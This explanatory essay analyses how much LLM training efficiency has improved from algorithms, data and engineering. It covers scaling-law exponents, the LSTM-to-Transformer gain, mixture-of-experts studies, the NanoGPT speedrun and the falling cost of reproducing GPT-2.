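An experiment that added components instead of removing them found almost no shortfall. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained variants of a small copy of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps each and counted how many steps each variant took to match the plain model's final loss. The table covers models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. FlashAttention runs the same calculation faster on a chip, so its FLOP gain should be about 1×.

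| Added to the plain model | Gain at 50 million | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multiplying the gains in the first three rows predicts a combined gain of 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger one, both within about 7% of the measured results. Combined gains therefore don't always fall far short of the product of the individual gains. The size of the gap depends on which components are involved, and probably on whether the researcher adds or removes them.

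### What two sizes can show

Sanderson and colleagues were mainly interested in whether gains depend on scale. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at every compute budget, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears at large budgets. They classify layer normalisation and rotary encoding as compute-independent. The compute-dependent group includes multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention mechanism, and sparse attention, in which each token uses information from only some of the earlier ones.

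Their results fit these labels only loosely. As expected from the labels, multi-query and sparse attention made the smaller model less efficient and had almost no effect on the larger one. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.48× to 1.80× when the model roughly doubled in size, and it would soon disappear if that trend continued.

The larger model's results also conflict with the paper's own definition of a gain. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the plain model within the 50,000 steps, so their gains should be at least 1×, but the paper reports 0.93× and 0.96×. The runs stopped after about a twelfth of the steps that full training takes, so they may mostly reflect how quickly a model learns at the start. Two model sizes this close together can't establish a trend over many powers of ten.

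### How different exponents make a gain grow

Whether a gain grows with scale depends on the exponents of the two methods' scaling laws. Let E again be the error that no model can remove. For the old method, suppose the loss above that floor falls with compute as:

L − E = A × C_old^(−a)

and for the new method as:

L − E = B × C_new^(−b)

To find the gain, set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the new method needs:

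C_new = (B/A)^(1/b) × C_old^(a/b)

The gain is the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

gain = C_old / C_new = constant × C_old^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's loss falls faster, b is larger than a and the gain grows with compute. With a/b = 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies it by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A method that cuts the compute needed by 5× at 10^16 FLOP would then cut it by about 79× at 10^22 FLOP.

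C here is the old method's compute. As a function of the new method's compute, the gain grows as C_new^(b/a − 1), which for a/b = 0.8 is about 1.8× for each tenfold increase in compute. Over six powers of ten, the gain rises 16-fold if C is the old method's compute and 32-fold if it is the new method's. A gain quoted "at 10^22 FLOP" is therefore ambiguous unless the author specifies which method used that compute.

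### From the LSTM to the Transformer

To measure the exponents, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Retro Transformers and modern Transformers at eight widths each, on the same collection of web text. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. They tuned the learning rate at several sizes, with equal effort for each design, then fitted a curve to the models with the lowest loss for their compute.

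The fitted exponents are 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. The LSTM's exponent is 0.72 times the modern Transformer's. The modern Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM therefore grows about 1.9× for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, or 2.4× for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

The effect is already visible in the experiment, where the modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. The floor in these fits is about 1.9, so the loss above the floor falls from 3.4 to 2.5 between those levels. With the fitted exponents, that reduction takes about 98 times as much compute for an LSTM and 27 times as much for a Transformer. The ratio of the two is 3.6, close to the measured 3.7-fold increase in the gain.

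Everything beyond that is extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth about 77× at the compute typical of notable models in 2017, and 352× at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their trend value for 2023. The second figure can be roughly reproduced in three steps:

1. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Retro Transformer's gain over the LSTM is 7.9 / 1.33, or 5.9×.
2. The exponents 0.067 and 0.089 make this gain grow 2.1× for each tenfold rise in the Transformer's compute. From 10^15 to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, that multiplies it by about 217, for a gain of nearly 1,300×.
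3. Developers at first gave Transformers the wrong balance of size and data, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a separate loss of 3.7×. Dividing by 3.7 gives about 350×.

Of the 1,300×, then, the experiments measured directly only a small part.

Translation results from 2017 give a rough check on the 77× gain. Sanderson and colleagues use published scores to estimate that the Transformer improved efficiency by 20× to 50×. The 50× figure is probably too high because it uses an ensemble as the older model. Both estimates are below 77×, but the tests are different, and both support a gain well above the 7.9× measured at the smallest scale.

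Ho and colleagues estimated a much lower value for the Transformer, 7× to 10×, using a regression that couldn't detect an advantage that grew with compute. If the experiments are right, part of what Ho and colleagues attributed to steady yearly progress may have been the Transformer's growing lead over older designs.

### The correction from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The 3.7× in the third step comes from a change in how developers divided their compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and others recommended spending most of any extra compute (C) on a larger model, with parameters growing as about C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27. Under Chinchilla scaling, parameters and tokens grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's experiments were misleading because the models were small, the parameter count excluded the embedding layer (which turns tokens into numbers), and the warm-up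 period was the same length for every model.

A simplified calculation shows what the wrong balance costs. Suppose that at the best balance, model size and training data contribute equally to the loss above the floor, and that each contribution shrinks with the same exponent α. If a developer makes the model k times too large and uses k times too little data, the total compute is unchanged but the loss rises. Reaching the same loss with the right balance would have taken less compute, by a factor of:

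gain = ((k^α + k^(−α)) / 2)^(2/α)

The table uses α = 0.35, a plausible value.

| How many times too large the model is | Gain from correcting it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1× |
| 3 | 1.5× |
| 7.5 | 3.7× |
| 10 | 5.4× |

Under Kaplan's rule, model size grows faster than it should by a factor of C^0.23, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies k by 1.7. Above the scale at which the two rules agree, the gain from correcting Kaplan's rule therefore grows with compute. Well below that scale, Kaplan's rule makes models too small, which also wastes compute. Gundlach and colleagues therefore find that the gap between the two rules first narrows and then widens as compute grows. In their calculation, the gap stays below 10× for most budgets from 10^16 to 10^24 FLOP.

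The 3.7× estimate comes from published scaling laws and rests on the assumption that developers followed Kaplan's rule. Ho and colleagues put the gain at only 1.25× to 1.6× in the later version of their paper. The disagreement affects how the total gain is divided but not its size, because any part not credited to a better balance between model size and training data is credited to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

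### Adding up to 3,360×

Gundlach and colleagues get a total efficiency gain of 3,360× for 2012 to 2023 by multiplying three factors, rounded here: 352× for the switch to Transformers, 3.7× for the correction to Chinchilla scaling and 2.6× for changes whose gain they treat as the same at every scale. The first two factors, whose gains depend on scale, account for about 88% of the logarithm of the total.

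Earlier versions of the paper had higher totals, mainly because the Transformer's extrapolated gain was about twice as large.

| Quantity | Earlier version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, loss of 5.3 | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, loss of 4.4 | 26× | 29× |
| Switch to Transformers at 2017 compute | 91× | 77× |
| Switch to Transformers at 1.3×10^22 FLOP | 725× | 352× |
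| Total, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Gain per year | 2.23× | 2.1× |

The two directly measured gains rose slightly and the extrapolated ones fell, so a small change in the fitted curves halved the total. A summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the paper, still gives the earlier result that two innovations account for 91% of the gains. That share is also for a different year and compute budget, 2025 and 2×10^23 FLOP. Forethought uses the earlier total for 2025, 21,400×.

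Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360× gain with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolated, but the two totals cover different periods. At 2.83× a year, a gain of 22,000× takes about 9.6 years, while 3,360× at 2.1× a year takes 11. Over 11 years, 2.83× a year would compound to about 93,000×, which is 28 times the experimental total rather than 6.5 times. It's safer to compare the yearly rates, 2.1× and 2.83×, or the halving times, about 11 and 8 months.

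The gap exists partly because the experiments hold the training data fixed and the total leaves out improvements in tokenizers, which split text into tokens. The paper's earlier version suggests gains of about 3× from better data and 1.6× from better tokenizers. Together they would raise the total to about 16,000×, or 2.4× a year.

### The same models with two rates of progress

A scale-dependent gain can make measured efficiency rise at a steady yearly rate even when nobody has a new idea. The gain of a Transformer over an LSTM grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.33. If developers kept the same Transformer design but trained it with 4.2 times as much compute each year, the growth rate that Gundlach and colleagues take from Epoch AI, the gain would grow by a factor of 4.2^0.33, or about 1.6, each year. Each year's model would then appear about 1.6 times as efficient as the previous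 one, relative to an LSTM.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* works through a case like this with a series of modern Transformers that also use mixture-of-experts layers, which it counts as a constant 2× efficiency gain. The series improves by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0% a year against ordinary dense Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at 2×.

Both rates are correct. The 63% describes how much harder it would be to match each new model with an LSTM, which nobody is going to do. The 0% is the relevant rate for a developer that already uses Transformers and wants to know how much cheaper its next model will be. A rate measured against a very old reference can therefore stay above zero for years without any improvement over current methods.

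The choice of reference also complicates the claim that compute caused most of the progress. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have stayed small without more compute, but LSTMs would have improved less from the same growth in compute. Since the gain comes from the two together, any division of credit between them is partly a convention.

### How much the extrapolation can bear

The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments used about 2×10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The fitted curves start at 10^16 FLOP, so they cover little more than one power of ten. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolate them by almost five more powers of ten, to 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

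The sensitivity test gives a wide range for the total gain. If the curves are held in place at 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be between 485× and 35,860×. If they aren't, it could be between 17× and 2.16 million×. Over 11 years, the narrower range is equivalent to 1.8× to 2.6× a year, and the wider one to 1.3× to 3.8×. The usual figure of 3× a year is above the narrower range but within the wider one.

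The measured gap depends heavily on how well the experimenters tuned the LSTM. With an exponent as low as 0.067, a small improvement in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute. If better settings lowered the LSTM's loss above the floor by 10%, it would need only about a fifth of the compute to reach the same loss, and the gap of 7.9× at the smallest scale would shrink to 1.6×. Such an improvement is plausible. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. By the same calculation, changing this setting was equivalent to using about 8× as much compute.

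Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. If the LSTM's true exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.067, the Transformer's gain would grow 9-fold instead of 25-fold as the LSTM's compute increased 100,000-fold.

The Transformer's measured gain depends heavily on the design of the baseline. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a modernised relative of the LSTM, and finds that xLSTM reaches a lower training loss for the same compute. Against this baseline, the Transformer's gain would be less than 1×. This doesn't refute the historical comparison, because xLSTM is itself a recent improvement that developers didn't have in 2017. But it suggests that networks that read text one token at a time don't have to have an exponent as low as the old LSTM's.

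The measured exponents for Transformers have better support. Other researchers using the same tokenizer and similar data found values from 0.092 to 0.106, close to the 0.093 measured here. But Hoffmann and others found 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer, so the exponent depends on more than the design.

The measured gains could be too low for two reasons. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, too short for a Transformer to benefit much from its strength with long texts. The paper also treats the gain from post-2017 changes as the same at every scale, although the fitted exponents of the Retro and modern Transformers differ slightly (0.089 and 0.093). The experiments are too small to tell whether that difference is real, but if it is, the 1.33× gain measured at 10^15 FLOP would grow to about 2.8× at 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

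### Disagreement about mixture-of-experts gains

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models are the clearest case for a higher total efficiency gain. In an MoE layer, many small networks called experts replace one large block, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without using more operations per token, as in gpt-oss-20b. Training compute depends on the number of parameters used for each token, called active parameters, rather than the total number of parameters.

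Gundlach and colleagues didn't train any MoE models, because the router is hard to get working at small sizes. They take the gain from MoE to be at most 2× and the same at every scale, based on a handful of earlier studies. Forethought cites two scaling studies to argue that this estimate is too low and that the gain grows with compute.

For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models and measured how many times more compute a dense model needs to match the loss of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. This gain rose with compute, and it was larger for models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token. For a model that activates 3.1% of its experts, the fitted formula predicts a gain of over 7× at 10^22 FLOP, growing about 1.3× for each tenfold rise in compute.

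Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction by training an MoE model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about seven times the compute but ended with a slightly higher loss. This comparison is stronger evidence than an extrapolation from tiny models, but it covers only one pair of models from one company.

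The other study, *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* by Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), reports even larger gains. They estimate that an MoE model trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and that the gain exceeds 40× above 10^25 FLOP. They trained over 100 models of up to 3.7 billion total parameters, so the 40× figure is a long extrapolation. The 20× figure is also sensitive to small errors in the loss. In their formula for dense models, a 20-fold compute saving corresponds to only a 17% difference in the loss above the floor, and a 5% error in that loss would change the saving by a factor of about two.

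*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives a much smaller figure. It fits one formula to more than 280 dense and MoE models, and illustrates the result with a 40% saving at 10^20 FLOP, a gain of 1.7×. The MoE models had a simpler design, with full-sized experts and only one active for each token. The gain still grows with model size and the number of experts.

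| Source | Gain over dense models | Change with compute |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | at most 2× | assumes none |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 1.7× at 10^20 FLOP | grows |
| Tian and colleagues | over 7× at 10^22 FLOP | grows about 1.3× per tenfold rise |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20× at 10^20, over 40× above 10^25 | grows about 1.15× per tenfold rise |

Clark and others (2022) had found the opposite trend, with the advantage of MoE disappearing above a certain model size. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the fixed training set of 130 billion tokens, which became too small as the models grew. MoE models need more data than dense ones to do well. In the formula of Ludziejewski and colleagues, the benefit of MoE shrinks if only the model grows and increases if only the training set grows. Developers normally increase both, which makes a growing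 gain more likely.

In three separate sets of experiments, the gain from MoE grew with scale, and a constant 2× looks too low for modern MoE designs. The question isn't quite settled, though. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, considers when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law instead of its exponents. If only the constants change, the gain has a fixed size, as Gundlach and colleagues assume.

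Replacing the 2× with 7× would raise the total from 3,360× to about 11,800×, or from 2.1× to 2.3× a year. Even that probably overstates the gains before 2024, since the fine-grained designs with the largest gains came afterwards. The change matters more for later models, most of which the older estimates don't cover.

### For whom the usual rate is too high

The usual estimate of 3× a year is far too high for anyone working at very small scale. The measured gain over an LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP is 7.9×, or 1.2× a year from 2012 to 2023. Allowing 2× for MoE, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers raises this to about 76×, or 1.5× a year. Small developers therefore seem to have gained much less from new algorithms than large ones.

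It's also too high for a developer whose compute is fixed at a moderate level. Using the earlier version's results, Forethought calculates that the total gain by 2025 would have been 155× for models trained with 10^18 FLOP, compared with 21,400× for notable models, whose training compute kept growing. Over the eight years from 2017, 155× is a doubling every 13 months, or 1.9× a year. Nearly all of that comes from replacing LSTMs with Transformers.

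A developer who already had Transformers in 2017 gained much less. The four later changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together gave a combined gain of 1.33×, or 2.7× if one trusts the individual training runs. Over six years, that is 1.05× to 1.2× a year. This leaves out better data, MoE and the correction to Chinchilla scaling, so it isn't an estimate of all progress since 2017. But it's hard to reconcile with the idea that small architectural improvements produce a steady 3× gain each year.

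For the largest developers, 3× a year may be about right or somewhat too low. The budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP is a trend value for notable models in 2023, but GPT-3 had already used about 3×10^23 in 2020. At 1.3×10^25 FLOP, the fitted exponents would make the Transformer's gain over an LSTM about ten times larger. The total gain would be about 32,000×, or 2.6× a year over the 11 years. Adding the rough allowances for data and tokenizers gives about 3.0× a year, and counting MoE at 7× instead of 2× raises this to 3.3×.

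These last figures come from extending the curves by eight powers of ten and multiplying gains that may overlap, so they are too imprecise to separate 2.6× from 3.3×. They also apply only to pretraining and compare new models with LSTMs. A large developer's rate of improvement over its own recent Transformers could be much lower, unless it keeps finding methods whose advantage grows with scale.

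## Savings that a count of operations misses

Developers pay for chip time, which depends on the number of FLOP, how busy the chips are, how precise their arithmetic is and how many runs fail. A method can therefore make training much cheaper, or make a much larger run possible, without any algorithmic efficiency gain as measured in FLOP. If these savings are large, 3× a year understates how fast costs are falling, even if it is right for FLOP.

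Chip time depends on FLOP as follows:

chip time = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours at 40% utilisation and about 5,600 at 50%, a saving of 1.25× with no change in FLOP.

### Cheaper runs and larger runs

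| Change | Does it lower cost? | Does it make larger runs possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher utilisation | Yes, in proportion | Only by freeing part of the budget |
| Lower precision | Yes, on chips built for it | Yes, because numbers take less memory |
| Memory-saving attention | Yes | Yes, for long passages |
| Parallel training | Rarely | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Longer context | Sometimes | It makes new tasks possible |
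| More stable training | Yes, through fewer wasted runs | Yes |

Precision is how many bits are used for each number. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the H100's peak speed, but real gains are smaller because some steps need the extra bits. On the leaderboard of nanochat, an open-source program for training small chatbots, switching to 8-bit arithmetic and a slightly larger model cut training time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours, about 4%.

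Attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with earlier ones, produces a table of scores that grows with the square of the passage length. For 100,000 tokens, one table has 10 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks and never stores all of it. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, credits it with making some training setups three times faster, but commenters reply that this speedup applies only to attention. If attention takes 30% of a run's time, making it three times faster makes the whole run only 1.25 times faster.

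Parallel training splits the work across many chips. A single H100 at 40% utilisation would take about 8,000 years to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP, while 100,000 of them would take about a month. Total chip time doesn't fall, and it often rises because the chips have to wait for each other.

Long passages were impractical in the original Transformer because they needed so much memory that the chips were left almost idle. Byrnes explains that multi-query attention solved this in 2019 with some loss of quality, most of which later designs recovered. YaRN adapts a model trained on short passages to much longer ones with little extra training, so it also saves money compared with training on long passages throughout.

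More stable training saves the compute that failed runs waste. If a share p of runs fail at the end and have to start again, each success takes 1/(1 − p) runs on average. Cutting failures from 20% to 5% therefore reduces the average compute per successful run by a factor of 1.19. But if runs above a certain size almost always fail, more stable training makes those runs possible.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

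The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a direct comparison between savings in FLOP and other kinds of savings. Contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a fixed collection of web text. The program that reaches a loss of 3.28 fastest on eight H100s wins. In an April review, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

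Hans Gundlach, who led the retraining experiments described above, analysed these records in 2026. He asked two AI systems, Claude and Codex, to estimate how many tokens and FLOP each record used, then compared the fall in FLOP with the fall in time. FLOP fell by a factor of about 28, and all other savings contributed a factor of about 1.1.

Gundlach treats the program that started the contest as equivalent to the methods of 2019, when GPT-2 came out. Spread over the seven years to 2026, a 28-fold gain is 1.61× a year. According to METR, a separate analysis by Parker Whitfill gives a similar rate for FLOP. But the yearly rate depends heavily on the choice of dates, as the training times show:

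| Period | Speedup | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 – January 2025 | 15× | 58× |
| January 2025 – March 2026 | 2.1× | 1.9× |
| May 2024 – March 2026 | 31× | 6.5× |
| The same 31×, dated from 2019 | 31× | 1.6× |

A good reason to use the longer period is that much of the early speedup came from catching up with several years of work, because METR finds that the first 20 records mostly applied ideas already published elsewhere. Across the whole contest, ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries account for 6.7× of the 31×, adapted ideas for 3.0× and new inventions for 1.6×.

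The 1.61× rate is close to the 1.58× that Gundlach's retraining experiments give for models of about 10^18 FLOP. He calls the match suspiciously close, and it only weakly supports either figure because the experimental rate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, while the speedrun started with a Transformer. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the total gain would be 2.85× based on the experiments and 6.8× at the speedrun rate.

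The contest also rewards changes that may not work anywhere else. For example, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a speedup from using 56 or 72 of a certain kind of control parameter instead of 64, for reasons its author doesn't fully understand. Gundlach found similar gains on the contest's medium track, but its model is still tiny, at about 350 million parameters. Over-fitting to the contest makes 1.6× a year too high as a general rate, but the fixed data and model size could make it too low, since they rule out gains from better text or a better balance between model size and amount of data.

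### Why the other savings came to only 1.1×

The 1.1× figure is weak evidence about earlier years because the starting program was already well optimised, with FlashAttention and other fast routines. Training a 124-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens takes roughly 7.4×10^18 FLOP, and eight H100s could perform at most 2.1×10^19 in 45 minutes. Utilisation was therefore already about 35%, and even perfect utilisation would have cut training time by less than a factor of 3.

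The 1.1× is also sensitive to error, because it is the small difference between two large changes, and AI systems estimated one of them, the fall in FLOP. If they overstated that fall by 20%, the other savings would be 1.3×.

Some individual changes look larger than the total. METR attributes a 30% speedup in one record to FlexAttention, a software tool for programming different forms of attention. But the tool makes it easy to skip distant tokens, which also reduces FLOP. Another change that contestants classed as engineering also saves operations, because it avoids computing both halves of a symmetric matrix. As runs get shorter, fixed delays such as loading data take up a larger share of the time, so some engineering work only stops utilisation from falling.

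### The falling cost of GPT-2

Cost figures for reproducing GPT-2 cover a longer period and reflect savings of every kind. They are for the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, or for a newer model of similar ability.

| Year | Hardware | Hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 | $256 | $43,000 |
| 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 | $28 | $672 |
| 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 | $24 | $73 |

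The 2019 and 2026 figures come from Andrej Karpathy, the researcher behind nanochat, whom Willison (2026) quotes. The 2024 figure is from Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*, which describes an earlier Karpathy project. Gundlach gives $43,000 to $50,000 for 2019. All are rental prices for the final training run, so they leave out salaries and failed attempts.

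The total fall in cost is about 600-fold, or 2.5× a year. That figure is already out of date, since Apidog, a software company, reports on its blog that a later nanochat run took 1.65 hours, which would cost about $40 at $24 an hour.

The drop from $672 to $73 is the easier one to interpret because both runs used the same kind of machine. The hourly price fell only 1.17×, while training time fell 7.9×, so better software, methods and data must account for nearly all of the saving. However, each run was judged to have matched GPT-2 by a different test, so the 7.9× isn't an exact like-for-like gain.

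### Dividing up the savings

The earlier drop, from about $50,000 to $672, is harder to split between causes because the hardware changed too. Gundlach estimates that operations per dollar improved about 10× and that the 2024 run used about 3× fewer FLOP because it trained on better text and repeated it fewer times. Together, these would reduce the cost to about $1,670. He attributes the remaining gap of about 2.25× to better utilisation and other savings outside the FLOP count.

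Byrnes divides the whole 600-fold fall instead:

| Source of the saving | Gundlach, 2019–2024 | Byrnes, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 10× | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | not separated | 5× |
| Better data and its use | 3× (all FLOP savings) | 8× |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.25× | 2.5× |
| Total | about 68× | 600× |

The similar figures in the optimisation row do not independently confirm each other. Gundlach's figure is what remains after dividing by two uncertain numbers, and Byrnes offers his whole breakdown as a plausible story that he didn't check in detail.

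Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile Gundlach's remainder is:

| Assumption | Remaining factor |
|---|---|
| Gundlach's figures, with a 2019 cost of $43,000–50,000 | 2.1–2.5× |
| The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second, not 1,979 trillion | 4.3–5.0× |
| GPT-2 went through its training text 20 times, not 10 | about 1× |
| The $8 hourly price covered four TPU chips, not one | 0.5–0.6× |

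The second row corrects a likely error in Gundlach's hardware estimate, which uses a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. The H100 reaches that peak only with 8-bit numbers or with a special pattern of zeros. The ordinary 16-bit peak is half as high, and using it gives a hardware improvement of about 5.5× in five years, close to a doubling every two years.

The last row could matter just as much. Google rented out TPU v3 chips in boards of four, and in Gundlach's own figures, $8 is the price of a board. If OpenAI used 32 single chips, the 2019 run cost only about $11,000. With both corrections, the remaining factor is about 1.1× to 1.2×, so these costs don't clearly show any large saving outside the FLOP count before 2024.

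Byrnes's factors are just as rough. His 6× for hardware comes from a gain of 30% a year over seven years, but doubling every two years would give 11×. To reach the same total, the other factors would then have to multiply to about 53× instead of 100×. The largest factor, 8× for data, is not based on a direct measurement.

Whitfill's estimate of the other savings is much larger. According to METR, he finds that training GPT-2 became 707 times faster on fixed hardware, including gains from 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention. FLOP savings of 1.6× to 1.7× a year explain 27× to 41× of that over seven years, leaving roughly 20× for everything else. The result is probably so large because old code running on a new chip can't use the chip's fast 16-bit circuits. GPT-2's original TPUs already had such circuits, so a comparison of actual costs would attribute much of this gain to better hardware.

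These results give a rough idea of how much the usual rate could rise if it covered chip time as well as FLOP. Byrnes's 2.5× over seven years is 1.14× a year, which would raise the usual rate from 2.83× to 3.2× a year. Whitfill's remaining 20× is about 1.5× a year, which would instead raise it to 4.3×. The higher figure is suitable only for comparing old and new programs on the same chip.

### The ceiling on optimisation

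Byrnes argues that these savings can't keep compounding, whatever their past rate. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and a number can't have fewer than one bit. Raising utilisation from 40% to 100% would save 2.5×. Going from 16-bit numbers to one-bit numbers would save another 16× if each halving of the bits doubled speed. The combined limit is therefore 40×, and real training would lose accuracy long before reaching it. Spread over ten years, even the full 40× would be 1.45× a year.

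Byrnes uses this argument against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. That rate compounds to about 16,000× over seven years. Amodei's definition of efficiency includes running a model more efficiently on its hardware, but Byrnes doubts that such optimisation could supply much of a gain that large without counting some hardware improvements twice. One commenter points out that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, but a ceiling would still limit how long these savings could contribute to that rate.

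Published utilisation figures support the argument. A commenter on Byrnes's essay lists 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The highest figure listed is 55%, for a system called MegaScale. The list shows that higher utilisation can't explain several years of threefold gains, though it doesn't measure engineers' progress on a fixed task, because the runs used different chips and anything from one to 32,000 of them.

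The ceiling applies to the cost of runs that developers could already do. It doesn't limit the value of changes that make new runs possible, which have no natural multiplier. Parallel training doesn't reduce total chip time and may increase it, but without it a run of 10^26 FLOP would take too long to be practical. Its gain could be called 1× or infinite, and neither number would help predict the cost of the next model. Similarly, Gundlach thinks FlashAttention and better parallel training matter mainly because they allow larger models.

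A yearly efficiency factor therefore understates the importance of this work. But it would be a mistake to multiply the factor to correct for this, because much of the work's effect already appears in the growth of training compute. It's more informative to report separately how large a training run or how long a passage the new methods allow.

### Why a large speedup isn't a yearly rate

How much engineers can save depends mostly on how wasteful the starting program is. Byrnes guesses that optimisation for fixed hardware could make a careless first version 20 times faster, and that perhaps a 3× speedup would still be available many months later. Some commenters think even 10× is too high. But a very wasteful program can improve several-fold in weeks without new discoveries about how to train models.

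Improving an already optimised program is much harder. For a July study of AI agents, METR (2026) interviewed two experienced speedrun contributors and estimated that each further 1% of speed takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then had several AI agents try to improve a recent record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but human work became more cost-effective after at most about $3,000 of spending. At METR's estimated price, $3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2%.

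Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a similarly small gain from far more computation. The agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that allows changes mainly to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters. After about 10,000 runs, they had cut training steps by 2%, from 2,990 to 2,930.

Even heavily optimised code can contain simple mistakes. One AI agent in METR's review found that the speedrun program had not been applying one of its settings for months. Fixing such an error is a one-time improvement, and converting the time saved to a yearly rate would assume that engineers could keep finding errors of the same size. Large developers also have less of this waste to remove, because their training programs are already well optimised.

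## Separating better data from better algorithms

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much models improved, subtracting what extra compute explains, and crediting the rest to better methods. If the training text also got better, the remainder includes that improvement too. Scaling laws don't separate it out because they include the number of tokens but not their quality. In the formula of Ho and colleagues, a trillion tokens of spam and a trillion tokens of textbooks give the same value of D, the dataset size. If developers used cleaner text in 2023 than in 2018, the benefit appears in the fit as an effect of the date.

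Experiments that train every model on the same data can't detect progress from better data. These experiments include the ImageNet comparison, the retraining of old designs and the NanoGPT speedrun.

A remainder also includes only those data improvements that help on the chosen measure. Ho and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia and an old collection of text. Training on a million worked mathematics problems would hardly lower that loss, but it could raise a benchmark score a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly predicts that better data will show up in benchmarks and applications but probably not in perplexity. Two published rates can therefore both include data improvements but count very different amounts of them.

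### The argument that most progress is data progress

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately instead of calling everything except compute "algorithmic". In his view, better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters have credited to algorithms, especially in the few years before he wrote.

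His main example compares two open model families, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Matching it with an endless supply of Llama 2's data would, he thinks, take many more powers of ten of compute. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that people test. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 saw large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. (Synthetic data is text that another model wrote.)

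Millidge also points to the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply human-made training data, which he puts at around $1 billion each. Developers presumably wouldn't pay that much for data that didn't improve their models. But revenue doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. The Qwen3 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality either, because Qwen3's dataset is also bigger.

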